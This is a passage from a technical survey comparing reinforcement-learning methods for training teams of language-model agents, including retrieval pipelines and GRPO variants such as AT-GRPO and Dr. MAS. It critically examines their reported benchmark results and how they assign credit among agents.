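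| Simple RAG, supervised fine-tuning | 44.49 | 43.36 | 44.36 |
| Best baseline | 46.49 | 44.51 | 45.92 |
| MMOA-RAG, warm start only | 44.69 | 42.97 | 46.71 |
| MMOA-RAG, fully trained | 48.29 | 46.40 | 48.59 |
| Gain over the best baseline | 1.80 | 1.89 | 2.67 |
| Gain over the warm start | 3.60 | 3.43 | 1.88 |

The best baseline on the two multi-hop sets is RetRobust, which trains the generator on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant documents. On AmbigQA it is Rewrite-Retrieve-Read, which uses PPO to train only a query rewriter. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the largest gain over a baseline, 2.67 points on AmbigQA, because the pipeline was already 0.79 points ahead after the warm start. On the multi-hop sets, the pipeline was behind the best baseline after the warm start, so reinforcement learning accounts for the whole lead. The tables don't report the spread over repeated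 runs, so it is hard to tell how much of a two-point gain could be chance.

Supervised fine-tuning helped far more than either. It improved simple RAG by 13.8 points on HotpotQA and 20.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Most of these gains seem to come from teaching the model to use the documents and answer briefly.

Chen, Yan and colleagues also trained smaller teams. A rewriter and a generator without a selector reached 47.94 on HotpotQA and 46.19 on 2WikiMultihopQA, so adding the selector raised the scores by only 0.35 and 0.21 points. In other experiments, they kept all three modules but excluded one from joint optimization. The full method did best, and excluding the selector did the least harm, which they attribute to the generator learning to ignore useless documents by itself. Excluding the generator gave the slowest training and the worst result on AmbigQA. These experiments may not cleanly isolate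 each module's effect, since an update for one role can change the others when they share weights.

The trained modules also worked with two other retrievers, BGE and E5, but their lead over the best baseline shrank. With BGE, MMOA-RAG led by 0.68 F1 points on HotpotQA and 0.32 on 2WikiMultihopQA. With E5, the leads were 1.38 and 0.38, and on a few other measures MMOA-RAG fell slightly behind. The choice of retriever mattered more than joint training. On HotpotQA, simple RAG with supervised fine-tuning scored 54.32 with BGE, six points more than MMOA-RAG with Contriever.

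In an out-of-domain test, a team trained on HotpotQA scored 45.62 on AmbigQA, while RetRobust scored 44.08 under the same conditions. The team trained on AmbigQA itself scored three points higher than the HotpotQA-trained team.

### The same kind of team without a warm start

In *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one shared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model to act as rewriter, reranker and answerer. The reranker does the same job as MMOA-RAG's selector. Their method, MHGPO, drops the supervised warm start and the value model. Like GRPO, it compares outputs in groups, but the agents' prompts may differ within a group.

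Each agent's reward is based on the F1 score of the final answers. The reranker's output receives the average score of the answers that followed from it, and the rewriter's output receives the average reward of the reranker outputs that followed from it. A penalty for faulty formatting then lowers the reward of any agent that makes such an error. In the strongest variant, the program samples four rewrites of a question, one document selection for each rewrite and four answers for each selection. If the four answers score 1, 1, 0.4 and 0, the selection and the rewrite behind them both receive 0.6. Averaging reduces noise, as it does in MALT's search tree, and it worked better than passing back the highest of the four scores, which lowered F1 on HotpotQA from 50.86 to 49.02.

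The untrained team scored 21.45 on HotpotQA, slightly less than the same model answering alone without documents. Training with MAPPO raised the team's score to 46.40, and the strongest MHGPO variant raised it to 50.86. After training on HotpotQA alone, MHGPO also scored higher than MAPPO on two other datasets, with 40.37 against 38.72 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 22.68 against 19.74 on MuSiQue. The gains over the untrained team, of up to 29 points, are much larger than MMOA-RAG's because the team started without fine-tuning and had to learn the formats as well as the task.

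When Chen, Yang and colleagues removed the format penalties and kept only the shared F1 reward, every method performed worse.

| Method | F1 with penalties | F1 without | Sub-queries with penalties | Sub-queries without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHGPO, forking at the rewriter | 49.53 | 44.02 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| MHGPO, forking at a random agent | 49.72 | 45.14 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| MAPPO | 46.40 | 35.00 | 2.1 | 10.3 |

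When the reward depends only on the final answer, the rewriter is not directly penalized for producing a long list of sub-queries. Any harm shows up only later, in the quality of the documents and the answer, and the shared reward is a weak signal of that harm. Chen, Yang and colleagues attribute MAPPO's steeper fall to its value model, which has to predict a single late reward for three different roles. Much of the orderly behavior in these pipelines therefore comes from small hand-written rules rather than from the shared reward.

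Training one role at a time showed where the improvement came from. The results are F1 on HotpotQA, averaged over three runs.

| Role | Only this role trained | All roles trained except this one |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | 46.15 | 33.69 |
| Reranker | 30.76 | 46.79 |
| Answerer | 29.03 | 48.98 |

Training all three agents gave the best score, 49.53, and Chen, Yang and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from shaping the three policies jointly. But training the rewriter alone recovers nearly nine-tenths of the improvement over the untrained team, while leaving the answerer out of training lowers the score by about half a point. The rewriter's importance fits a case the researchers describe, in which its queries late in training looked less natural to a human reader but suited Contriever better. In MMOA-RAG, however, the generator seemed to be the most important module on AmbigQA, so which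 agent matters most probably depends on the questions and on what the agents could do before training.

### Separate weights for ranking and answering

Song, Long and Chang (2026), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem*, object that MMOA-RAG makes modules with different functions share one model, so what they learn may conflict. Their system, CoRAG, trains a reranker and a Llama-3-8B-Instruct generator with separate weights. The reranker gives each document a numerical score and writes no text. Both train on a shared reward, which is 1 if the response contains the known answer and 0 otherwise.

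The reward reaches the reranker as labels for individual documents. During training the generator sees only the top-ranked document, so a success or failure involves one document and not several. The program averages a document's results over past iterations into a success rate $\bar{l}$, and then labels the document positive with probability

$$p = \alpha + (1 - 2\alpha)\,\bar{l}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, a document that led to success three times out of four gets a positive label 70% of the time. The reranker then learns to score positive documents above negative ones by a fixed margin. Early in training, when such records are scarce, Llama-3-8B-Instruct provides additional labels. A document's success rate still depends on both its quality and the generator's skill, and that skill changes during training.

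CoRAG was trained only on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and reached 71.2% accuracy there, against 66.2% for InstructRAG-FT, a fine-tuned generator. Swapping the trained components for their original versions shows that most of the improvement comes from the generator. Accuracy was 65.83% with both original components, 66.26% with the trained reranker and original generator, and 70.12% with the original reranker and trained generator.

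A generator trained with a fixed reranker scored only 66.54%, which suggests that joint training helped the generator even though the reranker improved little. Song and colleagues think the generator learned to cope with poor rankings, so improving the rankings added less to the reward. CoRAG also did worse than InstructRAG-FT on ASQA, where answers must combine and cite several sources.

In *CoSearch*, Zeng, Collins and colleagues (2026) first measured how much search agents trained by reinforcement learning could gain from better ranking. They moved any retrieved document that contained the known answer to the top of the agent's results. Average F1 over seven question sets rose from 54.6 to 62.6 with a 7-billion-parameter agent and from 44.0 to 55.8 with a 3-billion-parameter one.

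They then trained the search agent together with a ranker, a separate 7-billion-parameter language model. A fixed retriever supplies 50 passages for each query, and the ranker passes five of them to the agent. The agent's reward is the F1 of its final answer, with a penalty for broken format. The ranker earns a ranking score, which is the average of three scores of 0 or 1 for whether a passage containing the known answer appears in the top one, top three and top five. The final answer's F1 is added only if the ranking score exceeds 0.5, which requires such a passage in the top three. When none of the 50 passages contains the known answer, the ranker's reward is the F1 alone.

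| System | F1 with the 7B agent | F1 with the 3B agent |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, a single model | 53.3 | 42.8 |
| CoSearch's agent without a ranker | 54.6 | 44.0 |
| The agent with a fixed ranker | 55.3 | 46.0 |
| The agent and ranker trained together | 56.8 | 47.1 |

With the larger agent, the trained ranker scores 3.5 points higher than Search-R1 but only 1.5 points higher than the fixed ranker, which had already been trained on relevance data.

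When Zeng and colleagues trained the ranker only on the answer's F1, the team scored 55.2, no better than with the fixed ranker. Training it only on the ranking score gave 56.0. The shared answer reward added 0.8 points when combined with the ranking score, a good local reward, but could not replace it. Using one set of weights for the agent and ranker lowered the score to 55.9, which supports Song and colleagues' objection, though the drop was less than a point.

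*Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) gives the selector steadier answer feedback. For each question, it samples eight sets of five documents and has the generator answer ten times from each set, for a total of 80 answers. The share of correct answers estimates how well the generator can use the set. The selector's main reward favours sets with a success rate near 50% rather than the easiest ones. The method trains the selector and generator in separate stages, so it isn't joint training, though it is closely related.

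### Rewarding evidence that the answerer can use

When the only reward is for the final answer, a searcher can find the right document and still get no credit because the model that writes the answer misreads it. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) instead gives each role its own reward. Its system, DAC, has a searcher that repeatedly queries a retriever and a generator that answers from the results. During training, the generator may abstain if it judges the evidence insufficient. A simple program checks whether the evidence is sufficient, mainly by looking for the known answer in the documents.

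| Evidence | Generator's response | Shared answer reward | Searcher's reward in DAC | Generator's reward in DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sufficient | correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sufficient | wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| sufficient | abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| insufficient | abstains | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| insufficient | wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The generator could collect easy rewards by abstaining too often. To counter this, the training program adds irrelevant documents to evidence known to be sufficient, so the generator has to practise answering despite them. At test time, the generator is not allowed to abstain.

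When Park, Cho and Lee gave the searcher the plain answer reward instead, its searches improved more slowly, and the team's answers stayed less accurate than DAC's throughout training. When they rewarded the searcher only for finding sufficient evidence, its searches improved quickly, but the generator hardly got better at using what it found.

### Teams against one model that searches for itself

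The obvious alternative to a team is a single model that does everything. Search-R1 (Jin et al., 2025) trains a model to alternate between reasoning and search queries in one continuous text. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the model learns when to search, what to search for and how often, and its only task reward is the correctness of the final answer. R1-Searcher works similarly.

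Chen, Yang and colleagues prove that training a team is equivalent to training one model on one long transcript under three conditions: the agents share weights, every output receives the same reward, and each prompt contains all the earlier text that matters to its agent. Each token then has the same probability in both cases, so the policy gradients match. Real pipelines deliberately break the last condition. For instance, MMOA-RAG's generator is not given the documents that the selector rejected. A team with shared weights therefore differs from a single model mainly in the earlier text that its prompts leave out.

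The measured comparisons mostly favour teams, by small margins.

| Team | Single model | Measure | Single model's score | Team's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHGPO, strongest variant | R1-Searcher with PPO | F1 on HotpotQA | 47.2 | 50.9 |
| Same roles trained with MAPPO | R1-Searcher with PPO | F1 on HotpotQA | 47.2 | 46.4 |
| CoSearch, 7B agent | Search-R1 | average F1, seven sets | 53.3 | 56.8 |
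| DAC, Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | average exact match, seven sets | 39.6 | 42.3 |
| DAC, Qwen3-8B | Search-R1 | average exact match, seven sets | 45.6 | 47.2 |
| M-ASK, Qwen3-8B | Search-R1 | average exact match, seven sets | 45.6 | 37.8 |

Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the known one after minor clean-up. CoSearch has a size advantage because its ranker is a second 7-billion-parameter model. DAC's searcher and generator share one model, which makes its comparison fairer. Park, Cho and Lee ran M-ASK, an earlier multi-agent search system, themselves, and researchers may tune a rival system less carefully than their own. Another earlier team of agents, DART, beat Search-R1 by 0.7 points with Qwen2.5-7B and tied with it on Qwen3-8B. Splitting the work among agents evidently doesn't guarantee a gain, and even with the same three roles, a team scored above or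 below R1-Searcher depending on the training algorithm.

The credit problem also arises when training a single model. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) points out that two rollouts can both score zero although one found part of the evidence and the other found none. If every rollout for a question scores the same, group-relative training cannot use that difference. *OASES* (2026) trains one model both to search and to evaluate the search's progress, and rewards each step for how much it improves the expected outcome. *APEX-Searcher* (Chen, Kong and colleagues, 2026) separates planning from execution because a single final reward cannot distinguish a bad plan from a bad search. It trains planning by reinforcement learning with a reward for the plan, and searching by supervised fine-tuning.

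## Comparing outputs fairly when agents see different prompts

GRPO scores an output by comparing it with other outputs for the same prompt. In a team, most prompts occur only once because they contain what the agents have written so far. The trainer must either drop the comparison or compare outputs that answer different prompts.

### Groups of one

*STRONGER-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a coder and a tester. Both read the same programming task. The coder writes a program, and the tester writes a test, which consists of an input and its expected output. If the program's output doesn't match the test, both agents get another turn. Their new prompts contain the first program, the first test and the mismatch.

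Suppose the trainer runs this team four times on one task. In the first turn, the coder receives the same prompt in all four rollouts, so GRPO can compare the four programs. In the second turn, the coder's prompt contains a different program and a different test in each rollout. If GRPO compares only outputs from identical prompts, each output is in a group by itself. The group's mean reward then equals that output's reward, so the advantage is zero and the second turn provides no training signal for the coder. In a chain of agents, this problem begins with the second agent's first prompt.

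The trainer can instead put all four rollouts into one group, whatever the prompts contain. Every output in a rollout then receives the same advantage, based on the four final rewards. A coder that only had to fix a typo can therefore get a higher advantage than one that salvaged a badly broken program. Zhao, Hu and colleagues argue that this biases the advantages. It does make individual advantages misleading and adds noise, but with complete rollouts the average update still points in the right direction.

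Zhang writes in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that a fair comparison requires both outputs to start from the same state, including anything the prompt doesn't show, such as the contents of a database that a tool has modified.

### MAGRPO averages over whole rollouts

MAGRPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, accepts mixed histories. When a task takes several turns, it subtracts the group average separately at each turn and counts only the rewards still to come. With $r_t^{(g)}$ as the team's joint reward at turn $t$ of rollout $g$, every agent's response at that turn has the advantage $A_t^{(g)}$:

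$$R_t^{(g)} = \sum_{\tau=t}^{H-1} r_\tau^{(g)}, \qquad A_t^{(g)} = R_t^{(g)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_t^{(j)}.$$

Earlier rewards drop out because a later response cannot change them.

For example, suppose two rollouts have two turns each. The first earns 0.2 and then 0.8, and the second earns 0.6 twice. Their total returns are 1.0 and 1.2, so the first-turn responses get advantages of −0.1 and +0.1. From the second turn onward the returns are 0.8 and 0.6, so the second-turn responses get +0.1 and −0.1. The formula does not adjust for the different drafts from which the agents in the two rollouts started the second turn.

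Liu and colleagues' agents write at the same time without seeing each other's text. When there is only one turn, each agent therefore reads the same prompt in all $G$ rollouts, and its outputs can be compared fairly. All of their writing experiments and some of their coding experiments use a single turn.

The writing experiments use two Qwen3-1.7B models on two tasks. One task is summarizing a Reddit post, with one model writing a brief summary and the other a detailed one. The other is turning a paper's abstract into an introduction, with one model writing the background and the other the methods and experiments. The scores below are rewards as a percentage of the maximum.

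| System | Reddit summaries | Paper introductions |
|---|---|---|
| Single Qwen3-4B, untrained | 36.7 | 44.9 |
| Two agents writing in parallel, untrained | 23.2 | 59.6 |
| Second agent reads the first one's text, untrained | 21.7 | 87.7 |
| One round of discussion, untrained | 22.3 | 76.6 |
| MAGRPO | 94.5 | 93.1 |

None of the baselines was trained on this reward, which measures the length of the two texts, their shared vocabulary and their use of transition words, but not whether a summary is accurate. On the Reddit posts, the structure part of the score rose from 25.9 for the untrained parallel agents to 98.7 for the team trained with MAGRPO, so the team mainly learned to write texts of the required lengths. The trained team also produced text three times as fast as the single model, but the untrained parallel agents were nearly as fast, at 186 tokens per second against 202, so the speed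 comes from working in parallel.

In the coding experiments, one Qwen2.5-Coder-3B model writes a helper function and another writes the main function that should use it. Some of HumanEval's 164 programming problems are too simple to divide, so Liu and colleagues also built CoopHumanEval from problems that two agents can sensibly share. Unit tests provide an objective measure, and the table gives the percentage passed.

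| System | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Single 7B model, untrained | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| Single 7B model, trained with GRPO | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Two 3B agents in parallel, untrained | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Main agent reads the helper function, untrained | 56.4 | 55.2 |
| MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| MAGRPO, several turns | 68.4 | 75.0 |

The cleanest comparison is between the untrained parallel agents and one-turn MAGRPO, because the models and the workflow are the same. Training added 19.1 points on HumanEval and 31.1 on CoopHumanEval, but the one-turn team still passed fewer HumanEval tests than the single 7B model. The multi-turn team beat the trained single model on both sets, by 2.8 and 8.3 points, but it received error reports from a syntax checker and from running the code, while the single model answered once. These results show that a plain group average can train a small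 team over one or two turns, but not how well it works with long histories. Liu and colleagues claim success only for short tasks.

### AT-GRPO compares candidates at every turn

Zhao, Hu and colleagues' method, AT-GRPO, groups outputs by agent and turn so that those in each group again share an identical prompt. The paper is listed for the ICLR 2026 conference as *STRONGER TOGETHER*.

When it is an agent's turn, the training program samples $K$ candidate outputs for the agent's current prompt and scores each of them immediately. Candidate $c$ with score $r^{(c)}$ receives the advantage

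$$A^{(c)} = \frac{r^{(c)} - \mathrm{mean}(r^{(1)}, \ldots, r^{(K)})}{F(r^{(1)}, \ldots, r^{(K)})},$$

where $F$ is a scaling factor, in standard GRPO the standard deviation. All $K$ candidates go into the training data, but the team continues only from the one with the highest score. The next prompt contains that candidate, and the program again samples $K$ outputs for it. The score adds a local reward for the agent's own work to a reward for the team.

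Suppose the coder is in its second turn, $K$ is 4, and we ignore the local reward. The coder's four revised programs pass 90, 50, 50 and 10% of the known tests. The mean is 50% and the standard deviation is about 28 points, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. All four programs are revisions of the same faulty draft, so the differences in advantage don't come from different starting points. The program that passes 90% of the tests is then included in the next prompts.

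In the experiments, $K$ is 4 and a task lasts at most four turns, so a team of two agents writes up to 32 outputs per task, the same number as in four ordinary rollouts. AT-GRPO places every output in a group of four with a common prompt, whereas ordinary rollouts have matching prompts only in the first turn.

This method compares outputs fairly, but it has two drawbacks. As the algorithm is written, an output's advantage depends on its score at that turn and not on what happens later, so a draft that looks poor but makes the next revision easier gets a negative advantage. Training also continues from the best of four candidates at each turn, whereas a finished team writes only one output per turn and will often face worse drafts than those it trained on.

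### Why AT-GRPO needs a score at every turn

The program has to rank four candidates before the task is over. It can't do this with a reward given only at the end, because it continues the task from only one of them. To rank them by final results, it would have to finish the task separately from each candidate, usually more than once. MALT and MHGPO do something like this with their branching rollouts, but the computation required multiplies with every additional agent or turn.

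Zhao, Hu and colleagues chose tasks in which a program can grade unfinished work. In coding, every turn produces a complete program that the known tests can check, and in mathematics, every turn produces an answer. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the score is the share of boxes already in place. No comparable score exists for a planner whose first output is a research plan.

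The turn scores must also point toward eventual success. Zhao, Hu and colleagues prove that choosing the best-scoring action is optimal under the assumption that

$$r(s, a_1) > r(s, a_2) \;\Rightarrow\; Q^*(s, a_1) \ge Q^*(s, a_2),$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the result to expect after action $a$ in state $s$ if all later actions are the best possible. In other words, a higher score now must never mean a lower chance of success later. This assumption does most of the work in the proof, and it is easy to break. In a maze, the correct first step may lead away from the target, but the team reward in their path-planning task measures progress as distance to the target without regard to walls. An additional reward for moves on a true shortest path corrects this, but computing it requires a program that already knows the solution.

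Zhao, Hu and colleagues also tested a simpler reward that only registers whether the team succeeded and whether each agent used the right format. The 8B team's accuracy fell from 93 to 89% on path planning and from 96 to 93% on Sokoban, and stayed at 99.5% on Sudoku. The detailed hints therefore contribute little in these tasks. But a single output here can contain the whole solution, such as a complete list of moves or a filled-in grid, which a program can check at once. The test says little about tasks in which success becomes visible only after several agents have finished their work. (The table with these results also seems to swap the baselines for Sokoban and Sudoku, compared with the paper's main table.)

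### AT-GRPO on planning, coding and mathematics

The main experiments use Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. In Plan-Path, the agents must find a route through a 10×10 grid with obstacles. Sokoban uses a 6×6 grid and Sudoku a 4×4 grid. In these three tasks, one agent writes Python code to find a solution, and the other reads the code's output and decides on the moves. The coding and mathematics rows each average the published scores from three test sets. The last column is for agents with separate weights, and all figures are percentages of problems solved.

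| Task | Model | Single agent, GRPO | Team, untrained | Team, GRPO | Team, AT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-Path | 1.7B | 11.0 | 10.0 | 82.0 | 97.0 |
| Plan-Path | 8B | 47.0 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Sokoban | 1.7B | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 11.5 |
| Sokoban | 8B | 14.0 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 98.0 |
| Sudoku | 1.7B | 29.0 | 69.0 | 87.0 | 99.0 |
| Sudoku | 8B | 54.0 | 72.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Coding | 1.7B | 12.9 | 13.1 | 14.3 | 16.8 |
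| Coding | 8B | 24.9 | 30.0 | 24.9 | 32.6 |
| Mathematics | 1.7B | 13.5 | 20.7 | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Mathematics | 8B | 33.3 | 41.0 | 37.7 | 51.2 |

According to the abstract, AT-GRPO raises accuracy on long planning tasks from 14.0–47.0% for a trained single agent to 96.0–99.5%. The 14.0–47.0% range fits only the 8B model on Sokoban and Plan-Path. The 99.5% is a Sudoku score for agents with shared weights, and the single agent scored 54% on Sudoku, which is above that range. The 1.7B team never learned Sokoban properly.

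The abstract also reports average gains of 3.87 to 7.62 percentage points on coding and 9.0 to 17.93 on mathematics, with the smaller gain in each range belonging to the 1.7B model. Three of these four figures compare a team with separate weights against a single agent trained with GRPO. The 9.0 appears to compare a team with shared weights against an untrained single agent. The comparison used for the other three would give 8.8. Even then, the baseline is weak, since GRPO training lowered the small single agent's mathematics average from 15.1 to 13.5%.

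The single agent also lacks some of the team's capabilities. In mathematics, the team includes an agent that writes and runs Python code, while the single agent must reason without code. In the planning tasks, the single agent only carries out moves. Running code may therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it on Plan-Path, where a 1.7B code-writing agent trained alone reached only 14.5%.

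Comparing the trained team with the same team before training avoids this problem. Measured this way, the 1.7B model gains 3.7 points on coding and 1.5 on mathematics, and the 8B model gains 2.6 on coding and 10.2 on mathematics. Two of the three mathematics sets, AIME24 and AIME25, have only 30 questions each, so one question changes the score on either set by 3.3 points.

The last two columns compare ordinary GRPO with AT-GRPO, which adds fair grouping and also continues from the best candidate. The experiments don't separate the effects of these two changes. On Sokoban, the 8B team reached 98% accuracy with AT-GRPO, compared with 30% with ordinary GRPO. There was no difference on Plan-Path, where ordinary GRPO already reached 96%. On coding and mathematics, ordinary GRPO made the 8B team worse than it was without training, while AT-GRPO improved it. The 1.7B team improved with both methods.

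An ablation on Plan-Path with the 1.7B model compares joint training with training each agent alone. The separately trained agents scored 11% and 14.5% individually and 16% as a team, while joint training gave 96%. An agent trained alone never reads a teammate's messages, so it cannot learn how to use them. Swapping the roles of the two jointly trained models lowered their score to 6%.

In a test of larger teams on AIME24, several reasoners and code-writing agents passed their results to a judge. With seven agents, ordinary GRPO levelled off at 34.1%, and AT-GRPO reached 47.7%. The larger team did no better than the two-agent team from the main experiments, which scored 50 to 57% on the same set.

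Zhao, Hu and colleagues also compare AT-GRPO with three other ways of training a team, using the scores reported in those methods' original papers. On GSM8K with the small model Phi-3-mini, MAPoRL reached 81.0% and AT-GRPO 88.7%. But the AT-GRPO team scored 84.4% before any training, so nearly half of the lead comes from the team's design, which includes an agent that runs code. On a different base model, the untrained team already had more than two thirds of AT-GRPO's lead over MARFT. The third method, CURE, trains a coder and a tester together but gives them only one turn. It scored slightly higher than the untrained team on LiveCodeBench, 31.2% against 30.4%, and AT-GRPO raised the team to 35.3%.

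On coding, the team needs more computation per training step than the single agent. The team took about 8 minutes to generate outputs and 2 minutes to update, while the single agent took 4 minutes and 1 minute. On the games, the team generated outputs faster, in 1.5 minutes compared with 2.8, because it solved tasks early while the single agent often used up all its turns.

### Dr. MAS gives each agent its own average

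*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps ordinary rollouts and a single final reward, so it needs no turn scores. It changes only the mean and standard deviation used to compute the advantage. All the agents in a rollout receive the same reward, but their average rewards can differ because they take part in different rollouts, or write more often in some than in others.

In their search team, a verifier decides whether the team has enough evidence, then calls an answerer if it does and a searcher if it doesn't. Suppose this team runs eight times on one question and succeeds six times. The answerer writes once in each of the eight rollouts. The searcher writes once in each of four rollouts, two of which succeed.

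| Agent | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Team statistics: success / failure | Own statistics: success / failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerer | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 / −1.73 | +0.58 / −1.73 |
| Searcher | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.58 / −1.73 | +1.00 / −1.00 |

Normalizing with the team's mean and standard deviation gives the searcher's four outputs an average advantage of −0.58. The update then makes the searcher's queries less likely overall, although their lower success rate may only reflect that the verifier called for a search when the team was struggling. Normalizing with the searcher's own mean and standard deviation makes the advantages average zero, so the upward pushes on good queries balance the downward pushes on bad ones.

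For agent $k$, Dr. MAS uses

$$A_k^{(g)} = \frac{R^{(g)} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards attached to that agent's outputs. If the agent writes three times in one rollout, that rollout's reward counts three times.

Feng and colleagues calculate how much the team's statistics inflate an agent's updates. Apart from a correction for correlation, the mean squared gradient of agent $k$ equals its value with a mean squared advantage of 1, multiplied by

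$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the team's rewards. This factor is 1 for the answerer and $(0.25 + 0.0625)/0.1875 \approx 1.67$ for the searcher. Computing the mean and standard deviation separately for each agent makes it 1 for both. The constant offset in the searcher's advantages cancels over many rollouts, as any baseline does, but it makes each update larger and noisier.

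Feng and colleagues show that the gradients would grow without limit if the factor did, but a fixed group size limits the factor. In a group of $N$ rewards, none lies more than $\sqrt{N-1}$ standard deviations from the mean, so the factor is at most $N-1$. This limit is 4 in the search experiments, which use groups of five, and 7 in the mathematics experiments, which use groups of eight. In search, the mismatch can therefore at most double the typical size of a gradient. Yet in one search run, the searcher's gradient norm jumped above 80 and the calculation then broke down. A mismatch may have started this, but something else must have amplified it.

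The remedy has limits. An agent learns nothing from a question if it writes only once in the group or all its rollouts end the same way. Dividing each agent's advantages by a different number also changes the agents' relative influence on the update, so when they share weights, the combined update no longer points exactly along the gradient of the team's success rate, even for a single question. The prompts within a group also still differ. Dr. MAS corrects for searchers tending to work on harder cases than answerers, but not for one searcher having a harder case than another. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that credit assignment across agents and turns remains unsolved.

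### Dr. MAS on stability and accuracy

The mathematics team uses Qwen3 models and consists of a solver and a verifier that can request a revision. The search team uses Qwen2.5 models. Scores are accuracy averaged over 16 attempts per question, then over six mathematics sets or seven question-answering sets.

| Task and model | Weights | Single agent, GRPO | Team, GRPO | Team, Dr. MAS | Gain over team with GRPO |
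|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B | shared | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 | 2.2 |
| Mathematics, 4B | separate | 55.9 | 57.5 | 61.1 | 3.6 |
| Mathematics, 8B | shared | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 | 4.5 |
| Mathematics, 8B | separate | 56.6 | 58.1 | 60.7 | 2.6 |
| Search, 3B | shared | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 | 1.8 |
| Search, 3B | separate | 32.5 | 34.5 | 36.9 | 2.4 |
| Search, 7B | shared | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 1.1 |
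| Search, 7B | separate | 42.1 | 28.0 | 43.8 | 15.8 |

Feng and colleagues report relative gains of 5.6% on mathematics and 15.2% on search, or about 3.2 and 5.3 percentage points. Most of the search gain comes from the setting in the last row, where the team trained with ordinary GRPO stopped calling the searcher. Gains in the other three search settings were between 1.1 and 2.4 points. The 7B search team trained with Dr. MAS beat a trained single agent by only 0.4 points with shared weights and 1.7 with separate ones.

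The evidence on stability is clearer. With ordinary GRPO, the gradient norms of all three search agents spiked repeatedly, with the largest spikes in the searcher. With Dr. MAS, they stayed low and smooth. The mathematics team showed the same pattern. Dr. MAS also raised the 3B search team's score from 34.0% to 37.1% when Feng and colleagues combined it with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips whole outputs instead of single tokens.

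They tested the mean and the standard deviation separately in the setting where ordinary GRPO had collapsed.

| Mean | Standard deviation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| team | team | 28.0 |
| agent | team | 39.1 |
| team | agent | 42.9 |
| agent | agent | 43.8 |

Using either the agent's own mean or its own standard deviation alone prevents most of the damage, and the standard deviation helps more. But this setting is the exception among the eight, so we can't infer from it which change produces the smaller gains in the other seven.

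Feng and colleagues compared Dr. MAS with AT-GRPO's published scores for Qwen3-8B. Dr. MAS was ahead in five of six comparisons, by 1.5 to 4.8 points. In the sixth, AIME24 with separate weights, AT-GRPO scored 57.0% and Dr. MAS 44.6%. The two agent teams trained on different problems and had different roles, and only AT-GRPO's team could run code, so we can't tell from these scores which way of grouping is better.

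## Adding a reward for each agent's own work

A common way to reduce the noise in a shared reward is to add a local reward for each agent's own output. MMOA-RAG's format penalties are a small version of this, and AT-GRPO uses a larger local reward to rank its candidates. However, an agent may learn to earn its local reward in ways that make the team's result worse.

### The coder and the tester in AT-GRPO

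In AT-GRPO, agent $i$ receives the following reward at turn $t$:

$$r_{t,i} = \alpha\, r_t^{\text{team}} + r_{t,i}^{\text{loc}}.$$

Zhao, Hu and colleagues set the weight $\alpha$ to 1 and did not tune it. In coding, the team reward is the share of known tests the program passes. Each local reward is a weighted sum of simple checks.

| Agent | Weight | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coder | 0.1 | the program compiles |
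| Coder | 0.1 | the program runs a few known tests without crashing |
| Coder | 0.8 | the share of known tests that the program passes |
| Tester | 0.2 | the test runs and respects the input and output format |
| Tester | 0.8 | a reference solution passes the test |

The paper's appendix also lists a score for mutation analysis, which checks whether a test detects small deliberate changes to a correct program. The appendix gives this score another 0.8 in weight, but the weights should add up to 1, so it is unclear how the score counted toward the reward.

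The coder's local reward mostly repeats the team reward. A program that compiles, runs and passes a share $p$ of the tests earns $p + 0.2 + 0.8p = 1.8p + 0.2$. GRPO's advantages stay the same if every reward in a group grows by the same amount or by the same factor. The local reward therefore affects the coder's advantages only when some of the four candidate programs fail to compile or run.

The tester's four candidate tests, by contrast, cannot change the current program, so all four receive the same team reward, which cancels out when the trainer subtracts the group's mean. As the algorithm is written, the tester therefore learns only from its local reward, and its advantage does not depend on whether a test helps the coder in the next turn.

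### How a local reward can lower the team's result

Let $L_i$ be agent $i$'s expected local reward. In a team trained on complete rollouts, the mixture changes the direction of the agent's update from $\nabla_{\theta_i} J$ to

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\big(\alpha J + L_i\big).$$

Adding a local reward is harmless if the outputs that raise $L_i$ also raise $J$. If they don't, the agent may learn to produce outputs that raise its local reward but reduce the team's success.

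Suppose a tester earns a local reward of 1 for every valid test (one that a reference solution passes). It can write easy tests, which are usually valid but rarely expose a fault, or hard ones. The coder's first program is right half the time. The coder repairs 80% of the faults that tests expose and ignores invalid tests.

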